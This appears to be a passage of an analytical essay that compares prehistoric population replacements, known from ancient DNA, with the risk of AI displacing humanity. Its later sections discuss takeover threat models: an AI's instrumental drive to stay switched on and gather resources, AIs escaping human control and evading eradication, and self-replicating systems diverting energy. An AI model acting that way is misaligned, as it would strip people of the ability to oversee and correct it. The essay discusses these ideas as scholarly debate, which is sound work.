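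Plague could explain the later replacements only if it killed a great many people, hit the locals harder than the newcomers, and did so before the newcomers came. The evidence on each point is incomplete. Reich finds it hard to believe that people with the bacterium in their blood died of anything else, but Seersholm and colleagues are more cautious. The ages of the dead in the Swedish tombs do not suggest a catastrophe, and there were survivors to bury them all. The large number of infections could even mean that the disease was mild or chronic. A later strain circulated across Eurasia for over 2,000 years without markedly reducing Bronze Age populations.

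But early plague could kill. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* (Macleod, Seersholm and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the bacterium in 18 of 46 people from four Siberian cemeteries. At the largest cemetery, the deaths fell within a single generation, and an unusual number of the dead were children of about eight to 11. These people were mobile hunter-gatherers, so plague did not need crowded farming villages to spread, which weakens the idea that it was a special burden on Europe's farmers. People of similar ancestry went on living around the lake as hunter-gatherers for centuries afterwards, so the outbreaks did not lead to a replacement.

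The timing is also uncertain. The oldest plague DNA in *Yersinia pestis genomes reveal plague in Britain 4000 years ago* dates from roughly four centuries after Beaker pottery appeared in Britain. Earlier epidemics may have left no trace because the previous inhabitants cremated many of their dead, but there is currently no evidence that plague weakened them before the Beaker people arrived. Reich suggests that steppe people may have had some protection because the disease probably came from rodents in their homeland, but he offers no direct evidence for this.

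A population can collapse and give way to others even where plague was rare. At Bury, 50 kilometres north of Paris, people used one stone tomb in two periods, before and after the decline. Seersholm, Ramsøe and colleagues (2026), in *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, analysed 132 genomes from the tomb and found no relatives across the two periods. Only three of 74 people from the first period had detectable plague. Simulations in the study rule out full continuity, though some locals may have contributed to the later group. The later people got over 80% of their ancestry from a population that spread north from Iberia through southern France and reached the Paris area after about 2900 BCE. Pollen shows that forest grew back in the region between 2900 and 2500 BCE, which usually means people had abandoned fields and pasture.

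These newcomers were also farmers and had no obvious technological advantage over the people they followed. Seersholm and colleagues suggest that the decline left room for neighbours to expand and may have drawn in both the farmers from the south and the herders from the steppe.

A high turnover would mean something different if the local population had already collapsed. Suppose 9,000 migrants move into a region of 10,000 people, and the two groups merge peacefully and have equally large families. The migrants' share of later ancestry is 9,000 / 19,000, or 47%. If famine or disease had already reduced the locals to 1,000, the same migrants, behaving the same way, would supply 90%. Most of the difference between a mixture and a near-total replacement would then come from the collapse before the migrants arrived.

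This cannot be the whole explanation, because survivors can refill empty land as well as newcomers can. A weakened community is also easier to attack, so an earlier decline does not rule out violence. In the Paris area, the farmers from the south had lived there for about 500 years when people with steppe ancestry appeared, around 2500 BCE. This time the two groups mixed.

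## Whether the record gives a base rate, and whether it applies to AI

To get a base rate from ancient DNA, someone has to list comparable encounters and decide which outcomes count as displacement. For eight of the encounters described so far, there is an estimate of how much later ancestry came from the newcomers:

| Encounter | Newcomers' share of later ancestry |
|---|---|
| Farmers in most of Europe | 70–100% |
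| Farmers in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands | 50–60% |
| Corded Ware people in the same wetlands | 0–16% |
| Bell Beaker people in the Rhine-Meuse region | 82–87% |
| Bell Beaker people in Britain | 90–100% |
| Steppe ancestry in Iberia | about 40% |
| Steppe ancestry in South Asia | mostly under 20% |
| People from New Guinea and nearby islands in Vanuatu | about 90% |

If displacement means that newcomers supplied at least half of the later gene pool, it happened in five of the eight encounters (63%). If it means at least 80%, it happened in three or four (38% or 50%), because the farmers' share was above 80% in some parts of Europe and below it in others. If it means that the earlier inhabitants left no descendants, none of the eight certainly qualifies and the rate is zero, though the top of the range for Britain and for the first farmers would allow complete replacement. These rates only show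 how much the result depends on the definition, and none of them is a usable forecast.

Base rates from modern disasters also depend on the death threshold. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year for such events. With a threshold of 10%, the rate falls to 0.2% a year.

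### Problems with the count

Eight cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were independent and drawn at random, five out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to about 90%.

The eight cases are also not independent. Five belong to the spread of steppe ancestry, and the Beaker people of the lower Rhine and Meuse appear in two of those, once in their own region and once as migrants to Britain. Two more belong to one farming expansion, and only Vanuatu is unconnected to the rest. If the three expansions get equal weight, the rate for "at least half" rises from 63% to 80%, mostly because Vanuatu's weight rises from an eighth to a third.

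The boundaries between cases are also arbitrary. "Farmers in most of Europe" is one row, but it could as easily be split into ten rows for ten countries, all above half. The count would then be 14 out of 17, or 82%, with no new evidence.

Missing cases matter more, and they could raise or lower the rate. When a few traders or settlers arrive and their descendants blend in, they leave little for a geneticist to find. Adding a dozen such contacts would change the rate from five out of eight to five out of 20, or 25%. The table also omits newcomers who failed, such as the first modern humans in Europe. But some peoples may have vanished so completely that nobody has found their remains, and counting them would raise the rate.

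DNA survives best in cool, dry places, so the sample leans heavily towards Europe. It also leans towards people who buried their dead. Nobody has compiled a list of all prehistoric encounters between populations, so there is no way to tell how unusual these eight are.

The argument for applying the rate to AI is about what happens when a *more capable* group arrives, so whoever counts the cases must also judge which side was more capable without looking at who won. If every successful group counts as more capable, the rate will be high by definition. In Vanuatu, the people who lost most of their share of the gene pool had invented the canoes. The farmers who moved into the Paris area had no obvious advantage over those they followed.

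### Which past cases resemble AI

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) was an early attempt to estimate the danger using several reference classes at once. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, and Freitas-Groff was concerned with versions that surpass humans. He wanted a prior, a starting estimate to adjust in light of more specific arguments.

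He collected figures on how often new species drive others extinct, how likely asteroids and other known threats are to end humanity, and how often products turn out to have serious defects. He also looked at past inventions, existing AI systems, and the share of resources that governments and companies control. Depending on how he combined these, his prior for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six, and his prior for the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control ranged from 5 to 60%. He warned that the exercise was rough and full of judgement calls.

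He gave the most weight to the arrival of unusually intelligent species, where the estimates of extinction ran from zero to 67%. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans reached them. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average is about 6% across all eight species and 0.1% across some 450 primate species. These figures describe the same extinctions but differ in which species count as intelligent newcomers.

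Past inventions raise another problem, which is that humanity has never gone extinct. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule that avoids a rate of exactly zero. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, it gives

estimated rate = 0.5 / (*n* + 1).

The rate would be 6.25% with seven inventions and 0.6% with 81. The same rule could give a rate of 5.6% for zero total replacements in eight prehistoric encounters, but that figure would come almost entirely from the rule rather than the prehistoric evidence.

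Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep choosing whichever class suits it. Freitas-Groff thought the objection was informative but did not invalidate the exercise. Laying out the classes at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate, and his high estimates depended heavily on what humans had done to animals.

Freitas-Groff left out other human species. One reader objected that they were the closest match, since people facing AI are more like Neanderthals facing modern humans than like mammoths or lions. Neanderthals and modern humans wanted many of the same things, and humans and AIs might too. Freitas-Groff largely agreed and gave the animal comparison more weight as a result, but he thought the true rate for human species was too unclear to use. He thought modern humans had perhaps caused the extinction of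 one of about 18 species in our genus, or 6%, while a changing climate accounted for most of the others. He did not count species that disappeared by interbreeding.

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* blames our lineage for every extinction among "maybe a dozen or so" human-like species, which implies a rate close to 100%. The gap between 6% and 100% comes from a disagreement about what killed species that mostly left a few bones. Ancient DNA can do little to settle it, because it exists for only a few of those species. The best of it comes from Neanderthals and shows so much interbreeding that even the one extinction on Freitas-Groff's list is doubtful.

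The European replacements have far better evidence behind them, but they are a worse match for AI in one important respect, because the farmers were not a more intelligent species than the hunter-gatherers. These cases can show what better food production or organisation did for one group of people against another, but they contain no example of a large difference in intelligence, which is what most worries people about AI. The Neanderthal case may contain one, though the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is weak. At most it would show that a less capable population sometimes disappears, not that it usually does.

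### Newer estimates

Most newer figures come from asking people what they expect rather than from counting past cases. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, but they had chosen to attend, so they were hardly typical.

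The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a different outcome, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

Some individuals give much higher figures. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, he meant the probability that AI destroys or disempowers humanity before the end of 2030 if nobody deliberately slows its development.

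These numbers cannot be averaged, because they refer to different outcomes, dates and conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a probability of extinction means little without a defined outcome and period. A catastrophe could kill billions and bring down every government without causing extinction, since people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Something else would have to kill the survivors. The equivalent distinction in prehistory is between a turnover of 90% and one of 100%.

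Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Amanda Shendruk, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), objects that such personal probabilities have no data behind them. She is right that no record of similar events supports the number. Prehistoric replacement appeals partly because it seems to provide such a record, but it only helps if the causes of replacement would also operate between humans and AI.

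### No shared children

In prehistory, people who lost their land or way of life could still pass on their ancestry by having children with the newcomers. Humans and AIs cannot have children together, so if AI displaced humanity completely, no mixed population would remain to carry 10% of our ancestry.

A prehistoric population could lose most of its share of the gene pool by mixing with newcomers, without anybody dying. AI cannot displace us that way. As long as people go on having children with one another, ancestry turnover from AI is zero, even if AI systems run every government and own all the land. Ancestry turnover, the measure that makes the prehistoric record so precise, would therefore not register this loss of power.

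### Newcomers that people build

People design and train AI systems, and can test them and decide whether to release them, whereas hunter-gatherers had no such control over the farmers who displaced them. This control, if it works, is the best reason to expect a lower risk than the prehistoric cases suggest.

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models have no motive to dominate or exterminate anyone. Natural selection gave living things drives to survive and compete for resources because those without such drives died out. He argues that language models lack this history and instead produce outputs for people, take their goals from users' prompts, and absorb human values from the text they learn from.

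The usual reply is that a system could acquire such a motive without evolving it. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. Heylighen answers that no computer could work out the consequences of its actions in enough detail to pursue a single goal so relentlessly. That may rule out a perfect planner, but prehistoric farmers and herders displaced other populations without planning perfectly. Having an AI take its goals from users doesn't help either if a user gives it a destructive one. Some prominent researchers are much more worried than Heylighen about the near future. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

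AI might also begin to evolve. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare its development so far to the domestication of animals, because people choose which systems to keep and favour helpful and obedient ones. The danger would come if AIs could reproduce without human supervision, since selection would then favour whatever helped them spread. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. In Tierra, a computer simulation of the ecosystem kind, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites soon appeared among them.

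The two sides disagree about how safe the breeding is. Müller and his colleagues point out that breeding cows for milk and sheep for wool didn't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that keeps humans in charge of other animals. They add that anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published it for download.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess computers have far outstripped human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a fair point about intelligence by itself, but a chess program can only move pieces on a board, so it is weak evidence about systems that can act more widely. His answer on copying is stronger. People who breed AIs for different purposes are still breeders, like the thousands of villagers who produced many kinds of dog, and their varied aims make it less likely that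 all AIs will turn out selfish in the same way.

Boudry expects some AIs to escape human control eventually, and he accepts that they would be hard to eradicate, since each attempt would leave behind the ones best at evading it. He foresees a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs working on the human side. People could use these AIs much as migrants from New Guinea used the first settlers' canoes, as long as the AIs kept obeying them.

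### Land, food and energy

Much of the competition in prehistory was for land that could support only one way of life at a time. Early farmers took over hunting grounds because they needed fields, and hunter-gatherers lasted much longer in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, which farmers had little use for. AIs don't eat, and they have no obvious use for most of the places where people live, which should lower the risk of displacement.

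AI still needs electricity and somewhere to put its machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports a warning by Müller and his colleagues that people and AI already share energy and computing power, and that self-replicating systems would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. How soon depends on how fast the systems' use of resources grows. If machines used 1% of a scarce resource and their use kept doubling, they would take 64% after six doublings and need more than the entire supply after seven. People could halt the growth long before then only if they still controlled it.

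### Copying

Copying raises the risk more clearly. AI systems don't have to grow up, so their numbers can increase as quickly as the supply of chips and electricity allows. For newcomers to go from 10% to 90% of a population, their ratio to the existing population must grow 81-fold, or a little over six doublings. That takes nearly 160 years at one doubling per human generation but just over six years at one per year, which leaves far less time to notice a problem and respond.

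Patel told Clearer Thinking that a copied AI worker would also keep all the original's unwritten knowledge, which normally takes years to acquire, and that copies might later merge what they had learned separately. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network behind the study of evolvable AI, notes that AI could pass on acquired traits and redesign itself, whereas living things have to wait for useful mutations. Early human groups could neither copy all of a member's knowledge nor redesign themselves.

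Patel expected companies staffed entirely by AIs to need many years to learn to work well, as human organisations did. Exact copies of an AI would also share the same flaws, so a method that stopped one might stop them all.

### Losing economic value

Displacement can happen without an attack. The historian Matthew Lowenstein told the Hoover Institution that people facing AI could end up like horses in the twentieth century. For a long time, railways created so much new trade that demand for horses to haul goods over short distances grew, even though some people in the nineteenth century had predicted that canals and railways would make horses obsolete. Then lorries and tractors, helped by good roads, took over nearly everything a horse could do. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from over 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1970, or roughly 4% a year.

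Many people were still fond of horses, but they were unwilling to keep devoting huge areas of land to horse feed. Lowenstein fears that an AI with its own goals would make the same calculation about the resources that keep humans alive. His analogy improves on the prehistoric one by explaining how a long and mutually beneficial relationship could end badly.

Horses, however, owned nothing and could not vote, and people decided how many of them to breed. Humans would start out owning the AIs and the profits. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he did not think this would be enough to protect them. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Duvenaud expects people to live very comfortably at first. He thinks the danger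 would come later, if the machine economy grew so large that land or energy ran short. Keeping an acre for one family might then look like an indefensible waste. He estimated a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

He conceded that he had no decisive argument that people would fail to keep even a small share of so much wealth, and that keeping them alive might be very cheap. The aristocrats are also a better example of losing power than of dying out, since they have living descendants, some of whom are still rich.

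Duvenaud's argument is harder to answer. He argues that Western governments have treated people well for the last few centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. The need for labour also helps explain why conquerors such as the Normans left the peasantry in place. Where newcomers didn't need the locals' labour, as with the first farmers in Europe, the locals often contributed little ancestry to later generations. An AI economy that needed no human workers would be more like the farmers than the Normans in this respect.
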